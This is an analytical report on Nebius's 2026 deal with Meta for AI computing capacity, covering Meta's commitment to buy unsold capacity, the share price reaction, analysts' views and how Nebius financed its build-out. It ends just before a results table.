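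Nebius may have charged Meta less for the dedicated capacity in exchange for this protection. It also has to be ready to serve Meta in clusters designed for many smaller customers, and it gives up the chance to get higher prices for any of that capacity it sells to Meta.

### Why Meta may have accepted the duty

Nebius said in its press release that Meta made the commitment "in connection with access to these NVIDIA Vera Rubin deployments". Most likely, Meta agreed to buy the unsold capacity partly in return for early access to the new chips. But "in connection with" could also describe a much looser arrangement, and Nebius did not repeat this link in its summary of the contract.

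Meta may have received early access to Nvidia's new racks in return for its commitment to buy unsold capacity. That access was worth more to Meta in March 2026 than by December, when Nvidia was shipping the racks in quantity, but the commitment lasts much longer.

MBI Deep Dives offers two other guesses about Meta's motives. It thinks the more likely one is that Meta got the $12 billion of dedicated capacity for noticeably less than the market price. The other is that Meta was confident it could earn a decent return on the additional capacity if it had to take it.

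A discount on the dedicated capacity could offset a fairly large loss on the additional capacity. Suppose that the dedicated capacity would have cost $13.3 billion without the commitment, so that Meta saved about $1.3 billion. Suppose also that Meta has to buy 40% of the $15 billion of additional capacity, for $6 billion. Meta could use that capacity, so it would lose only the difference between the price and what the computing is worth to it. If the computing is worth 80% of the price, Meta loses $1.2 billion, slightly less than it saved. If it's worth half the price, Meta loses $3 billion, more than twice what it saved.

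Neither company has confirmed a discount, so these figures only show how the exchange could work. The second guess is also plausible, because Meta said in January that it was short of computing capacity. But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that Meta will want extra machines in 2030.

Meta can also bear the risk much more easily than Nebius can. At $3 billion a year, the full commitment would cost less than 3% of the cash that Meta's business generated in 2025. For Nebius, $3 billion is about equal to its forecast revenue for all of 2026. A loss that could make it hard for Nebius to pay its debts would be expensive for Meta but would hardly threaten the company. Meta could therefore offer this protection for less than it was worth to Nebius, so the deal could benefit both.

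A general fall in demand for AI computing is the worst case for Meta, because Nebius would have more unsold capacity when Meta might also have spare machines. Meta would still have to buy from Nebius and, if the price is fixed, would pay the rate agreed before demand fell while other suppliers were offering discounts.

The commitment gives Meta little help if demand exceeds expectations, because other customers can then outbid it for all the additional capacity. Meta had counted cloud contracts among the ways it kept its plans flexible, but this part of the agreement gives Nebius most of the flexibility.

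Meta may not have to buy any capacity at first, judging by demand in 2026. Boroditsky said in May that four or more customers were typically competing for every GPU Nebius brought online, and in August he said demand for large contracts was still growing. Meta's risk is greater towards the end of the decade, when the first cloud contracts expire and customers can choose newer chips.

### Nvidia's similar undertaking to CoreWeave

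Nvidia had already accepted a similar obligation. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed in a regulatory filing that Nvidia must buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers do not use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). The companies first announced the deal in April 2023, and it runs through 2032. Nvidia said it wanted to be sure of having computing capacity when it needed it, since large data centres take a long time to build.

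The following table compares the two commitments with an ordinary reservation and a buyer's option.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether the buyer takes the capacity | Who bears the cost if no other customer wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation, such as Meta's $12 billion of dedicated capacity | Buyer and supplier, when they sign | Buyer |
| Buyer's option, such as Microsoft's right to buy about $2 billion more | Buyer, after signing | Supplier, unless the buyer uses the option |
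| Meta's unsold-capacity commitment to Nebius | Nebius, through its sales to others | Meta, up to $15 billion |
| Nvidia's undertaking to CoreWeave | CoreWeave, through its sales to others | Nvidia, under a contract valued at $6.3 billion |

Nvidia has a stronger reason than Meta to make such a promise. It owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips, so it benefits when CoreWeave is confident enough to build another data centre. Nvidia may earn more from the additional chip sales than it pays for unsold capacity. Meta doesn't profit from Nebius's purchases in this way, which is another reason to think it got something else in return, such as a lower price or earlier access.

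Nvidia's commitment to CoreWeave ends in 2032, so a CoreWeave data centre that opens in mid-2030 would have at most two and a half years of protection, whereas a listed Nebius cluster that opened on the same day would have five.

Nebius also depends more on Meta's commitment than CoreWeave does on Nvidia's. Nvidia's $6.3 billion was about 11% of the $56 billion in contracted revenue that CoreWeave reported in late 2025, while Meta's $15 billion is almost half of the $32 billion that Microsoft and Meta have firmly ordered from Nebius. A disagreement over what counts as "unsold" could therefore hurt Nebius much more than a similar dispute with Nvidia would hurt CoreWeave.

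## The share price reaction in March 2026

Nebius's shares closed at $129.85 on Monday 16 March 2026, up 15.0% from $112.95 the previous Friday. Asianet Newsable noted that this was still 8% below their highest price of the past year. The rise added about $4.3 billion to the company's market value.

### Price and volume on 16 March

Most of the rise came before the market opened. Reuters reported a gain of more than 15% in pre-market trading, when relatively few shares change hands. *Nebius stock price forecast after the $27 billion Meta Platforms deal* (Nyaga, 2026) put the pre-market price at $130. The shares then opened well below that and recovered during the day.

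| 16 March | Price | Change from Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-market | About $130 | 15% |
| Open | $124.95 | 10.6% |
| About an hour after the open | $128.25 | 13.5% |
| Day's high | $132.30 | 17.1% |
| Close | $129.85 | 15.0% |

RTTNews' *Nebius Shares Climb 14% On Expanded Meta AI Infrastructure Agreement* (2026) gives the second and third prices, and MarketBeat's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS) Shares Up 15% After Analyst Upgrade* gives the day's high. Accounts of the rise disagree because other reports that day used different intraday prices, such as $128.65 (up $15.70, or 13.9%) and $127.14 (up 12.6%). Reports also differ slightly on the starting price. Soni and Sterling (2026), writing for Reuters, gave Friday's close as $112.50, which would make the rise 15.4%.

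Investors traded about 34.3 million shares, roughly two and a half times the daily average of 13.9 million.

### CoreWeave, Meta and the wider market

The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 1.0% that day and the Nasdaq composite 1.2%, mainly because oil prices fell, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/16/2026* (2026). AI companies did better than most. Nvidia gained 1.6% on the day that Huang told its annual conference he now saw at least $1 trillion of orders for its Blackwell and Rubin chips by 2027.

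CoreWeave rose 5.9%, from $81.11 to $85.86. *Neocloud Stocks Skyrocket* (Bleeker, 2026) linked the gains across the sector to the Meta agreement. Investors apparently took the contract as evidence that large technology companies would keep renting AI infrastructure, even though it went to a CoreWeave rival. CoreWeave fell 4.4% the next day, according to MarketBeat, losing most of the gain.

Meta closed 2.2% higher, at $627.45. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) attributed the rise to a Reuters report that Meta planned to lay off up to 20% of its staff as its AI costs rose. The Nebius agreement probably mattered little to Meta's shareholders, because the dedicated capacity will cost Meta an average of $2.4 billion a year, about 2% of what it planned to invest in 2026.

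Some of Nebius's rise probably had nothing to do with Meta either. MarketBeat gives the shares a beta of 4.02, meaning that they have tended to move about 4% for every 1% move in the market. On that basis a 1.0% rise in the S&P 500 would have lifted Nebius by about 4% with no news at all. This leaves about 11% for the agreement, or $3.1 billion. (Nebius had been trading again for only 17 months, so its beta is a rough estimate.)

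### The rise in dollars

Nebius reported 253.9 million shares outstanding at the end of March. At that share count, the $16.90 rise in the share price added $4.29 billion to the company's market value, taking it from about $28.7 billion to $33.0 billion.

This count leaves out Nvidia's new investment. According to Simply Wall St, Nvidia had paid for pre-funded warrants, which are rights to receive shares later for almost no further payment. Reuters put the stake at 8.3%, or somewhat more than 20 million shares, so including it would add nearly $400 million to the rise in market value.

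The $4.3 billion rise in market value equals 36% of the $12 billion of dedicated capacity and 16% of the $27 billion headline figure. Nebius received none of that money, but a higher share price lets it raise funds by issuing fewer shares. Raising $1 billion would have taken 8.9 million new shares at Friday's close and 7.7 million at Monday's.

### Why $27 billion of sales is not $27 billion of profit

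Nebius will spend most of the revenue from Meta on chips, buildings, electricity, staff, interest and tax. The payments also don't start until 2027 and probably continue into 2032, and a dollar due in 2032 is worth much less to a shareholder than a dollar today.

A short calculation shows how profitable the agreement would have to be to justify the rise by itself. It rests on these assumptions:

- Meta pays $2.4 billion at the end of each year from 2027 to 2031, for the dedicated capacity only.
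- Nebius borrows the full cost of the equipment and repays the debt as the equipment wears out, so the profit left after interest and tax is cash for shareholders.
- Shareholders want a return of 10% a year, so $100 due in a year is worth about $91 now.
- The machines are worth nothing when the Orders expire.

Meta's $12 billion is then worth $8.4 billion in March 2026. For the profit to be worth $4.3 billion, Nebius would have to keep 51 cents of every dollar Meta pays. If shareholders want a 15% annual return, which is reasonable for such a volatile share, Nebius would have to keep 60 cents.

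The next table adds the $15 billion of other capacity, on the generous assumption that it all opens on the same schedule and that Meta or another customer pays the full amount. The last column removes the part of the rise that the general market probably caused.

| Revenue counted | Value in March 2026 at 10% | Margin that justifies $4.3 billion | Margin that justifies $3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
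| $12 billion | $8.4 billion | 51% | 37% |
| $27 billion | $19.0 billion | 23% | 16% |

Nebius's margins were far below these. In the first quarter of 2026 its operating costs were 132% of revenue, although much of that paid for growth and wouldn't recur for each large contract. Counting only the direct cost of the service (26% of revenue) and depreciation (53%), Nebius would keep 21%, or $2.5 billion of Meta's $12 billion. If it borrowed $6.4 billion for the equipment at 7% and repaid it in five equal yearly instalments, it would owe $1.3 billion in interest. Tax at 25% would then leave about $0.9 billion, or 7% of revenue.

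The real margin could well be better than 7%. Depreciation was probably high in early 2026 because Nebius's recently installed machines had not yet earned a full quarter's revenue, and the racks may still be worth something in 2032. The margin could also be worse, since a customer as large as Meta can bargain for a low price. But it's hard to get from 7% to 51%, and even 16% on the whole $27 billion looks difficult.

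So investors either expected the agreement to be far more profitable than Nebius's existing business, or they were paying for something besides the profit on it. The second explanation seems more likely, because the agreement also improved the outlook for the rest of the company in ways the calculation leaves out. It made further contracts of this size more plausible and loans easier to get, and it reduced the chance that Nebius would fill its new sites with chips nobody rented.

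The calculation also assumes that the agreement was a complete surprise. Volozh had been telling investors since September to expect more large contracts, so Friday's price presumably already reflected some expectation of one. If so, investors valued the agreement at more than the rise in the share price, and they expected an even higher margin than the calculation implies.

### What was new and what investors already knew

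Investors learned the terms of the agreement on 16 March, but they already knew that Meta was a customer. The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026) called the agreement a ninefold expansion of the November order and put Meta's total contracted spending at $30 billion. Both figures include the $15 billion that Meta may never have to pay.

Nvidia had announced its $2 billion investment on 11 March, and MarketBeat reported that Nebius shares rose 16.1% that day, from $96.43 to $112.00. Several articles on 16 March listed the investment among the reasons for that day's rise, although the price already reflected it. Measuring the effect of the Meta agreement from $96.43 gives a rise of 35%, more than double the correct figure.

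In its headline, MarketBeat attributed the rise in Nebius's shares to an analyst's upgrade, but it listed the Meta agreement first among the causes. The analyst firm, BWS Financial, raised its price target on the same day that Nebius announced the deal.

Nebius left its 2026 guidance unchanged because deliveries would start only in 2027, so the rise came entirely from investors' expectations for later years. In April, Goldman Sachs likewise raised its revenue estimates for 2027 to 2030 by about 30% to 54% but left its 2026 estimate unchanged, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs resets Nebius stock price target for rest of 2026* (2026).

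### The optimistic analysts

Three firms published new price targets for Nebius on or around 16 March. A price target is an analyst's estimate of where a share will trade, usually in a year's time.

| Firm | Rating | Target | Above Monday's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWS Financial | Buy | $200, up from $130 | 54% |
| D.A. Davidson | Buy | $200, up from $150 | 54% |
| Citi | Buy (first rating) | $169 | 30% |

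Asianet Newsable reported that Citi's price target was almost 50% above the last close, but this is true only of Friday's close. Bank of America followed on 24 March with a buy rating and a $150 target, according to Webull.

Alexander Platt of D.A. Davidson argued that the agreement confirmed Nebius as one of the leading neoclouds, in the same tier as CoreWeave, and expected the company to sign another very large customer within a year. Meta had tried Nebius on a smaller order before this one, so its return is some evidence of good service. It is weaker evidence of profit, since a customer may also return because the price is low.

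Citi's Tyler Radke focused more on what Nebius sells besides chips, describing it as an emerging hyperscaler that designs its own data centres and hardware and provides the software for running AI models. Radke expected it to gain market share quickly. This argument concerns the AI cloud and applies only indirectly to the dedicated capacity, because Meta has its own engineers and so has less need of Nebius's software.

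Khan (2026), writing for the market-data site Barchart, argued that Meta guarantees a minimum revenue for the new clusters. With Meta as its "anchor tenant", Nebius could build with confidence and still sell the extra capacity to start-ups at higher margins. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Nebius had not disclosed Meta's price and investors did not know how large that minimum was. If Meta's price was below cost, the guaranteed sales would limit Nebius's losses but not prevent them.

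Khan also cited option prices, which allowed for a share price of almost $171 by mid-June. Such prices measure how far traders think a share could move in either direction. They also allowed for a fall to around $89, so they were not a forecast of a rise.

### The sceptical case

Few analysts were openly negative. Asianet Newsable counted ten of thirteen with a rating of buy or better, two with hold and one with strong sell. MarketBeat also listed an "equal weight" rating from Morgan Stanley, with a target of $126, and a sell rating from Weiss Ratings, but both ratings dated from January, before the agreement.

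The main worry was the cost of building. Nebius planned to spend $16–20 billion in 2026, five or six times its forecast revenue for the year. SiliconANGLE, reporting Holger Mueller's views, noted that Nebius, like CoreWeave, can't pay for its hardware upfront and relies on loans and share sales. Mueller argued that the contract almost doubled Nebius's customer commitments and would make the company more attractive to investors. (The contract raised commitments by about 60% counting only the firm $12 billion, and more than doubled them counting all $27 billion.) A sceptic could still object that existing shareholders pay for the growth, through interest or a smaller stake. Nebius sold $4 billion of convertible notes soon afterwards.

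MarketBeat noted that Nebius had missed analysts' forecasts a month earlier, with fourth-quarter revenue of $227.7 million against an expected $246 million. It also cited valuation models that suggested the shares were overpriced relative to the company's future cash flows. The ratio of price to sales depended heavily on which year's revenue was used. Khan put it at about 54, which matches Friday's market value divided by 2025 revenue. Monday's market value was about 10 times the revenue Nebius forecast for 2026.

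Seeking Alpha's *Nebius: Implications Of The $27 Billion Meta Deal* calculated that Nebius was valued at only 3.4 times future revenue and recommended buying the shares. It projected annualized run-rate revenue of $12.4–14.4 billion in 2027, up from $7–9 billion in 2026. The increase is $5.4 billion at both ends, a fifth of $27 billion, so the projection appears to assume that Nebius will have opened and filled every cluster in the agreement by the end of 2027. Nebius had promised only to start delivering the dedicated capacity early that year.

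The same article warned investors to watch profitability and Nebius's reliance on Meta. The agreement made Nebius less dependent on Microsoft, whose share of its large committed orders fell from about 85% to 54%, while Meta's share rose from about 15% to 46%. The two companies still accounted for all of these orders, and both were building their own data centres.

Freedom Capital Markets rated the shares a strong buy in February but downgraded them to hold in April because the price had risen 70% in about two months. The rise was uneven, and on 30 March the shares closed at $92.26, according to MarketBeat, lower than before either Nvidia's investment or Meta's agreement.

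## How Nebius has financed the build-out since March 2026

Nebius will start collecting Meta's fees for the dedicated capacity in 2027, but it has to buy the chips and finish the buildings first. Nebius's reported prices and payback periods imply that new capacity costs roughly $40 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 120 to 200 megawatts that Meta has probably reserved would cost about $5–8 billion, and the clusters covered by Meta's commitment to buy unsold capacity would cost another $6–10 billion.

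Nebius is also building for Microsoft and its own AI cloud. Its capital expenditure was $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.7 billion in the second, according to *Nebius Group N.V* (2026), an equity research note based on company filings. ServerNews reports $7.3 billion for the third quarter and $15.43 billion for the first nine months of the year, almost eight times revenue in that period.

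In November Nebius raised its spending forecast for the year from $20–25 billion to about $27 billion, which leaves about $11.6 billion to spend in the last three months. It expects to spend $40–45 billion in 2027, more than three times its forecast revenue for that year.

### Nvidia's $2 billion and the March notes

Nvidia announced its investment on 11 March, five days before Nebius announced the Meta agreement. It bought pre-funded warrants for 21,065,936 Nebius shares, paying $94.94 per share up front, about 1.5% below the previous day's close. It can exercise the warrants later for another $0.0001 per share.

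Nebius pays no interest on Nvidia's $2 billion and never has to repay it, but someone who owned 1% of Nebius will own about 0.92% once Nvidia takes its shares. Raising the same amount at the late-August share price of $213.93 would take fewer than half as many shares.

Nebius next borrowed by selling convertible notes. It had planned to sell $3.75 billion but raised the amount to $4 billion when it set the terms, which it published on 18 March (Nebius, 2026). The purchasing bank then used part of an option to buy more, bringing the total at closing to $4.34 billion (Nebius, 2026). Nebius's shares closed at $116.33 on 17 March, losing four-fifths of the previous day's gain. The prospect of new debt and new shares probably contributed to the fall, although CoreWeave's shares also fell that day.

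The notes pay little interest, 1.25% a year on those due in 2031 and 2.625% on those due in 2033, but Nebius must repay 120% of what it borrowed. At maturity, the holder of a $1,000 note due in 2031 can choose between $1,200 in cash and about 5.46 shares. The shares are worth more than the cash only if they trade above roughly $220, although the official conversion price is $183.22. Nebius will issue about 23.8 million shares if every holder of the March notes converts, and will owe $5.2 billion if none does.

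An executive said after the debt sale that Nebius was "well-funded" for the $16–20 billion it then planned to spend in 2026, according to Reuters' *Nebius says "well-funded" for AI race after closing $4.3 billion debt raise* (2026). Two months later, Nebius raised the plan to $20–25 billion and needed more money.

### Share sales and the July loan

In the second quarter Nebius sold 12.7 million shares on the exchange at an average of $224 each. Alonso told investors that this raised about $2.8 billion, according to the translated transcript in Zhitong Finance's *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. The sales were part of a 25-million-share programme announced in November 2025, when selling all 25 million would have raised about $2.7 billion, slightly less than Nebius later got for about half of them. At the end of June, it could still sell another 12.3 million.

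On 17 July Nebius (2026) announced its first loan secured on installed GPUs and a customer's contract. It borrowed about $775 million until October 2030 at 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, put the total rate at roughly 6.8%, or about $53 million in the first full year if Nebius has repaid nothing. (Alonso called it a mid-single-digit rate in August, which suggests something a little lower.)

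Two Nebius subsidiaries, in Delaware and Finland, took out the loan and pledged substantially all their assets to the lenders, The Energy Mag reports. The parent company's guarantee covers only specified "bad acts" by the borrowers and some services that other Nebius subsidiaries provide. If the customer stopped paying, the lenders could take the GPUs but could not normally demand the missing money from Nebius Group. Shareholders avoid dilution, but the lenders have first claim on the cash from this contract.

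The lenders relied mainly on the customer's credit, which helps explain Nebius's rate. In August, CoreWeave had to pay 5.5 percentage points above SOFR on one of its loans, according to *Nebius Group N.V.* The two loans may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the customer's credit saved Nebius.

Nebius did not name the customer, but Meta's smaller order of November 2025 fits best. The contract securing the loan was already "in the servicing phase", and Nebius had fully deployed the November order by February, while it still had several tranches to deliver to Microsoft. Nebius also reported more than $40 billion of additional contracts with companies with strong credit ratings, beyond the one securing the loan. The other known contracts total $44.4 billion, including the $15 billion commitment, if the November order secured the loan, but at most $29.9 billion if Microsoft's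 contract did. The customer could also be one that Nebius has not announced.

### The August notes

In August, Nebius sold another $5.75 billion of convertible notes (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises on Nebius Group’s Upsized US$5.75 Billion Convertible Senior Notes Offering*, 2026). The table compares them with the March notes. The last column gives the approximate yearly cost to Nebius if holders never convert, counting interest and the extra repayment.

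| Notes | Amount | Interest | Conversion price | Owed at maturity | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, due 2030 | $3.45 billion | 0.50% | $313.46 | $3.8 billion | 3% |
| March, due 2031 | $2.59 billion | 1.25% | $183.22 | $3.1 billion | 5% |
| March, due 2033 | $1.75 billion | 2.625% | $180.31 | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| August, due 2034 | $2.30 billion | 4.50% | $324.65 | $2.9 billion | 7% |

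The high conversion prices of the August notes limit dilution for existing shareholders. If all the August notes converted, Nebius would issue about 18 million shares, fewer than for the March notes, although it borrowed $1.4 billion more in August. But holders are less likely to convert at $313 than at $183, so Nebius is more likely to have to repay the August notes in cash.

Nebius also persuaded some holders of its older notes, due in 2029 and 2031, to exchange $800 million of them for about 15.8 million shares. It thus cancelled about $51 of debt for each share it issued, when the shares were trading above $210. Holders could already expect to receive most of those shares eventually, because the older notes had a conversion price far below the market price. Nebius recorded a one-off cost of $49.5 million in the third quarter for getting holders to convert.

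By 22 October the share price had fallen to $158.89, below the conversion price of every series in the table. If it stayed there, Nebius would have to pay about $11.9 billion between 2030 and 2034, from its own cash or new borrowing.

### The Citi bridge loan

Nebius signed a loan of up to $3.5 billion with Citibank on 17 October. *Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes the terms, based on Nebius's filings. Interest starts at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, and the margin rises by a quarter of a point every 90 days to a maximum of 3.5 points. Nebius must repay the loan by 16 October 2027 but can repay early without penalty.

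A bridge loan funds a company until it can arrange longer-term financing, and the rising margin gives Nebius a reason to do so quickly. If Nebius borrowed the whole amount, the increase from 2.75 to 3.5 percentage points would cost it about $26 million a year. The deadline matters more, because Nebius has to replace or repay $3.5 billion in the middle of its most expensive year so far, when it will also be delivering Meta's first clusters.

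Nebius's shares fell 7.3% on the day of the announcement, according to Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). Investors were already nervous about debt in the sector. Reuters' *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth* (2026) reported that a sharp fall in CoreWeave's bonds had triggered a sell-off in AI infrastructure shares the week before.

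Nebius has not disclosed how much of the loan it has drawn, but it probably needs much of it. It had $7.43 billion in cash at the end of September and planned to spend $11.6 billion by the end of the year. The full $3.5 billion from Citi would bring its cash to $10.9 billion. Customers' payments or further borrowing would have to cover the difference, unless some of the bills fall due in 2027.

### Borrowing against the Meta agreement

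By the end of November 2026, Nebius had not announced a loan secured specifically on the March agreement. The July loan is backed by machines already in operation, while Nebius had yet to deliver Meta's dedicated capacity.

Citi may nevertheless have a claim on the agreement. Its borrowers include Nebius, Inc., the subsidiary that signed with Meta, and they gave Citi security over substantially all their assets. The parent also pledged its shares in Nebius, Inc. If Nebius defaulted, Citi could try to take over the company that holds the Meta contract. But the security has exceptions that Nebius hasn't listed, and Meta's contract could be one of them.

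This could complicate a later loan against Meta's fees, because the new lenders would want first claim on them. Nebius could use the new loan to repay Citi, or ask Citi to release that part of its security. Judging by the July loan, Nebius will probably pay for Meta's clusters with notes, prepayments and the bridge loan, deliver them, and then borrow against the fees to pay for the next data centres.

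It is less clear whether lenders would accept Meta's commitment to buy up to $15 billion of unsold capacity as security. Nebius includes at least part of this commitment in the $40 billion of contracts it offers as a basis for more loans, but no lender has publicly accepted it. The July loan is not a precedent because it relies on a customer that was already paying for specific machines.

How much the commitment is worth to a lender depends largely on whether it covers capacity that falls vacant later. Suppose a listed cluster earns $600 million a year and costs $140 million to run, leaving $460 million for debt payments. The July loan requires the borrowers to have at least 1.15 times the cash they need for debt payments, so on the same terms this cluster could support payments of up to $400 million a year.

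Suppose customers using 40% of the cluster leave. If Meta has to replace them at the same price, the lenders are unaffected. If it doesn't, revenue falls to $360 million, leaving only $220 million to cover the $400 million due. A lender who can read the full contract could check which applies. If the contract were ambiguous, a careful lender would probably assume the worse outcome and lend less.

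### Prepayments

Customers have become one of Nebius's main sources of cash. Their prepayments covered 50–60% of the related capital expenditure in its four largest AI cloud deals of the second quarter of 2026, and more than 100% in qualifying deals signed in the third quarter.

The accounts show the effect. In the first half of the year, Nebius's operations brought in $4.5 billion of cash, but $4.4 billion of that matched an increase in deferred revenue, mostly prepayments. Over nine months the increase reached $7.83 billion, according to 智通财经's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). (As in 2025, some of that may be bills that customers had yet to pay.)

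A prepayment brings no new shares and no bank interest, but Nebius gives up part of its later income. Take a two-year contract for 10 megawatts at $25 million per megawatt a year, worth $500 million in total, on equipment and buildings that cost $400 million:

| Share of capital expenditure prepaid | Paid in advance | Still to raise elsewhere | Monthly fee during the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400 million | $20.8 million |
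| 55% | $220 million | $180 million | $11.7 million |
| 100% | $400 million | $0 | $4.2 million |

In the last row Nebius borrows nothing, but for two years it has only $4.2 million a month for electricity, staff and contributions to other projects. A company that funds construction with fees paid in advance needs new customers to keep prepaying as it grows.

If a data centre opens late, a customer that has already paid may want its money back after Nebius has spent it on chips. Nebius hasn't disclosed its refund terms.

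The third-quarter figure of over 100% may describe a fairly small group of contracts. Nebius reported more than $12 billion of new contracts since the start of July, but its remaining performance obligations rose only from $37.5 billion to $38.7 billion by the end of September, after it earned just under $1 billion. New contracts therefore seem to have added only about $2.2 billion in the quarter, and customers probably signed most of the $12 billion in October and November.

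Nebius has not confirmed that Meta prepays under the March agreement. Boroditsky's remark about hyperscalers prepaying could refer to Microsoft alone, and nothing links Nebius to the $5 billion in cash that Meta had set aside for an unnamed supplier.

The company's forecasts suggest that any prepayment from Meta is well below the cost of the clusters Nebius is building for it. Nebius expects customers to prepay about $10 billion in 2026, or 37% of its capital expenditure, and $17–20 billion in 2027, or 38–50%. If Meta, Microsoft and everyone else paid as much in advance as the best third-quarter customers, these shares would be much closer to 100%. The forecasts are only weak evidence about Meta, because they also cover capacity that doesn't have a customer yet.

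### The money needed for 2027

Nebius expects to cover 75–85% of its 2027 capital expenditure without selling shares or taking on general company debt. ServerNews reports that the funding includes prepayments, loans secured on contracts and the company's own cash, while 智通财经 mentions only the prepayments and secured loans.

The percentages come to about $30–38 billion. Prepayments would cover $17–20 billion of that, leaving $10–21 billion to come from secured loans and perhaps Nebius's own cash. The only such loan Nebius had announced, in July, was for $775 million. If Nebius had no spare cash, it would need about thirteen loans of that size to raise even $10 billion.

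Larger contracts should support larger loans. If the July loan rests on Meta's $2.9 billion order, Nebius borrowed about 27 cents for each dollar of the contract's original value. At the same rate, the Microsoft contract and Meta's dedicated capacity would together support about $7.9 billion. The $15 billion commitment would add $4 billion if lenders counted it in full, bringing the total above $10 billion. Lenders may well lend more per dollar on newer contracts, particularly if customers have paid little in advance and most of the fees are still to come. But they would probably want to see the machines running first, and Nebius will deliver many of them during 2027.

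The remaining 15–25% of spending comes to another $6–11 billion. Nebius could raise it by selling shares, issuing more convertible notes or taking out ordinary company loans. At October's price of $158.89, raising it all from shares would mean issuing about 38 to 71 million of them, compared with 21 million for Nvidia's investment. Nebius could also delay buying chips, except those needed for capacity it has already promised to Meta or Microsoft.

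### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Critics call Nvidia's investment circular because Nvidia gives Nebius $2 billion, which Nebius spends on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports sales that it partly paid for, and other investors may mistake them for independent demand. *Nebius Group N.V* extends the objection to the customers. AI laboratories prepay neoclouds with money from investors who expect profits that the laboratories have yet to make, and Nvidia invests in some of these companies too. Nvidia's August filing listed commitments of $25 billion to buy shares in other companies and $36 billion to AI cloud partnerships.

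Nvidia's direct contribution is small. Its $2 billion investment equals about 7% of Nebius's planned capital expenditure for 2026, and nine days later Nebius closed a sale of more than $4 billion in notes. Nvidia's stake may have reassured the buyers of those notes. Unlike most investors, though, Nvidia can also profit from Nebius through chip sales. If it made 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, $4 billion of additional orders would recover its $2 billion even if the Nebius shares became worthless. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence that Nebius is a good business than the same investment from a pension fund would be.

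The research note responds that in 2026 the large technology companies raised or maintained their spending plans, GPU rental prices rose, and no neocloud had reportedly defaulted on a contract. This is good evidence that demand is real today, but it doesn't show how much of that demand depends on investors' money. A boom funded by investors would also raise prices and keep defaults low until the funding stopped.

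The objection is weakest for the Meta agreement, because Meta can pay Nebius from its advertising business, which does not depend on Nvidia or venture capital. It is stronger for the AI cloud, where young laboratories provide some of the largest contracts and prepayments. If these laboratories lost their funding, prepayments would probably fall before demand for computing did, and Nebius would have to borrow more just as lenders became cautious. Nebius has since signed multi-year contracts with established software companies such as Databricks and Snowflake, which reduces this risk somewhat.

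### How fast the chips lose value

At the beginning of 2026 Nebius started assuming that its servers and network equipment last five years instead of four. Equipment that cost $600 million, for example, now adds $120 million a year to expenses instead of $150 million. The change improves reported profit but doesn't affect cash. *Nebius Group N.V* estimates that under the old assumption Nebius's second-quarter operating loss would have been about $241 million instead of $176 million.

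That $65 million difference is larger than the $50.4 million operating profit Nebius reported for the third quarter, when it had more equipment to depreciate. Nebius would therefore probably have reported an operating loss if it had assumed a four-year life. Its forecast of breaking even before tax in the last quarter of 2027 also depends on the five-year life.

The investor Michael Burry argues that two or three years would be more realistic, and that large cloud companies will otherwise overstate their profits by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases much better chips every year or two, so customers may soon refuse to pay much for the old ones. Other companies don't agree on a period. Alphabet and Oracle assume six years and Meta assumes 5 to 5.5, while Amazon has cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five.

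Rental prices in 2026 support the longer estimates. Nvidia introduced the H100 chip in 2022, and neoclouds were still renting it for a median of $4.17 an hour in August 2026, according to commercial price trackers cited in the research note. Nebius reported that prices for its older GPUs had risen more than 30% in one quarter. However, these prices come from a severe shortage. If supply catches up, customers will choose the newer chips, and the old ones will also use electricity that could run better machines.

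A long contract protects Nebius from much of this risk, because Meta has to pay for five years even if the Vera Rubin chips are obsolete after three, provided Nebius keeps them working. The shorter AI cloud contracts depend on a quick payback. Nebius put this at 22 months for its second-quarter deals and 19 months for comparable third-quarter deals lasting one to three years. According to ServerNews, the calculation is based on revenue, so it leaves out running costs.

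The next table deducts about $3 million a year per megawatt for running costs, an estimate from Nebius's second-quarter accounts. It assumes that capacity costs $40 million per megawatt and excludes interest, central overheads and tax.

| Contract | Yearly price per megawatt | Left after running costs | Share of the $40 million recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud, one year | $25 million | $22 million | 55% |
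| AI cloud, two years | $25 million | $44 million | 110% |
| AI cloud, three years | $25 million | $66 million | 165% |
| Meta, five years, low price | $12 million | $45 million | 113% |
| Meta, five years, high price | $20 million | $85 million | 213% |

A three-year cloud contract at current prices easily recovers the investment, even if the chips are worth nothing afterwards. A one-year contract leaves almost half the cost to be recovered from a later customer, so Nebius depends on prices staying high. The result of the Meta contract depends on its undisclosed price. At $12 million, Nebius would have only $5 million per megawatt left for five years of interest and overheads.

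Chips that Nebius bought in 2026 will have no value in its accounts by the end of 2031, but some of the notes that financed them are due in 2033 and 2034. If Nebius spends the early income on new data centres, it will have to repay those notes from the earnings of machines it has not yet bought.

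## Delivery, results and customer concentration, May to December 2026

Nebius's revenue was $1.96 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about six and a half times as much as a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). It beat analysts' revenue forecasts in both August and November. Its shares jumped after the August results but fell sharply after the November results, when Nebius disclosed that some of its capacity would open late.

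### Revenue and guidance in the three quarterly reports

The table shows Nebius's results in millions of dollars. The last row is the fourth-quarter revenue Nebius would need to finish the year at $3.0 billion, the bottom of its forecast range.

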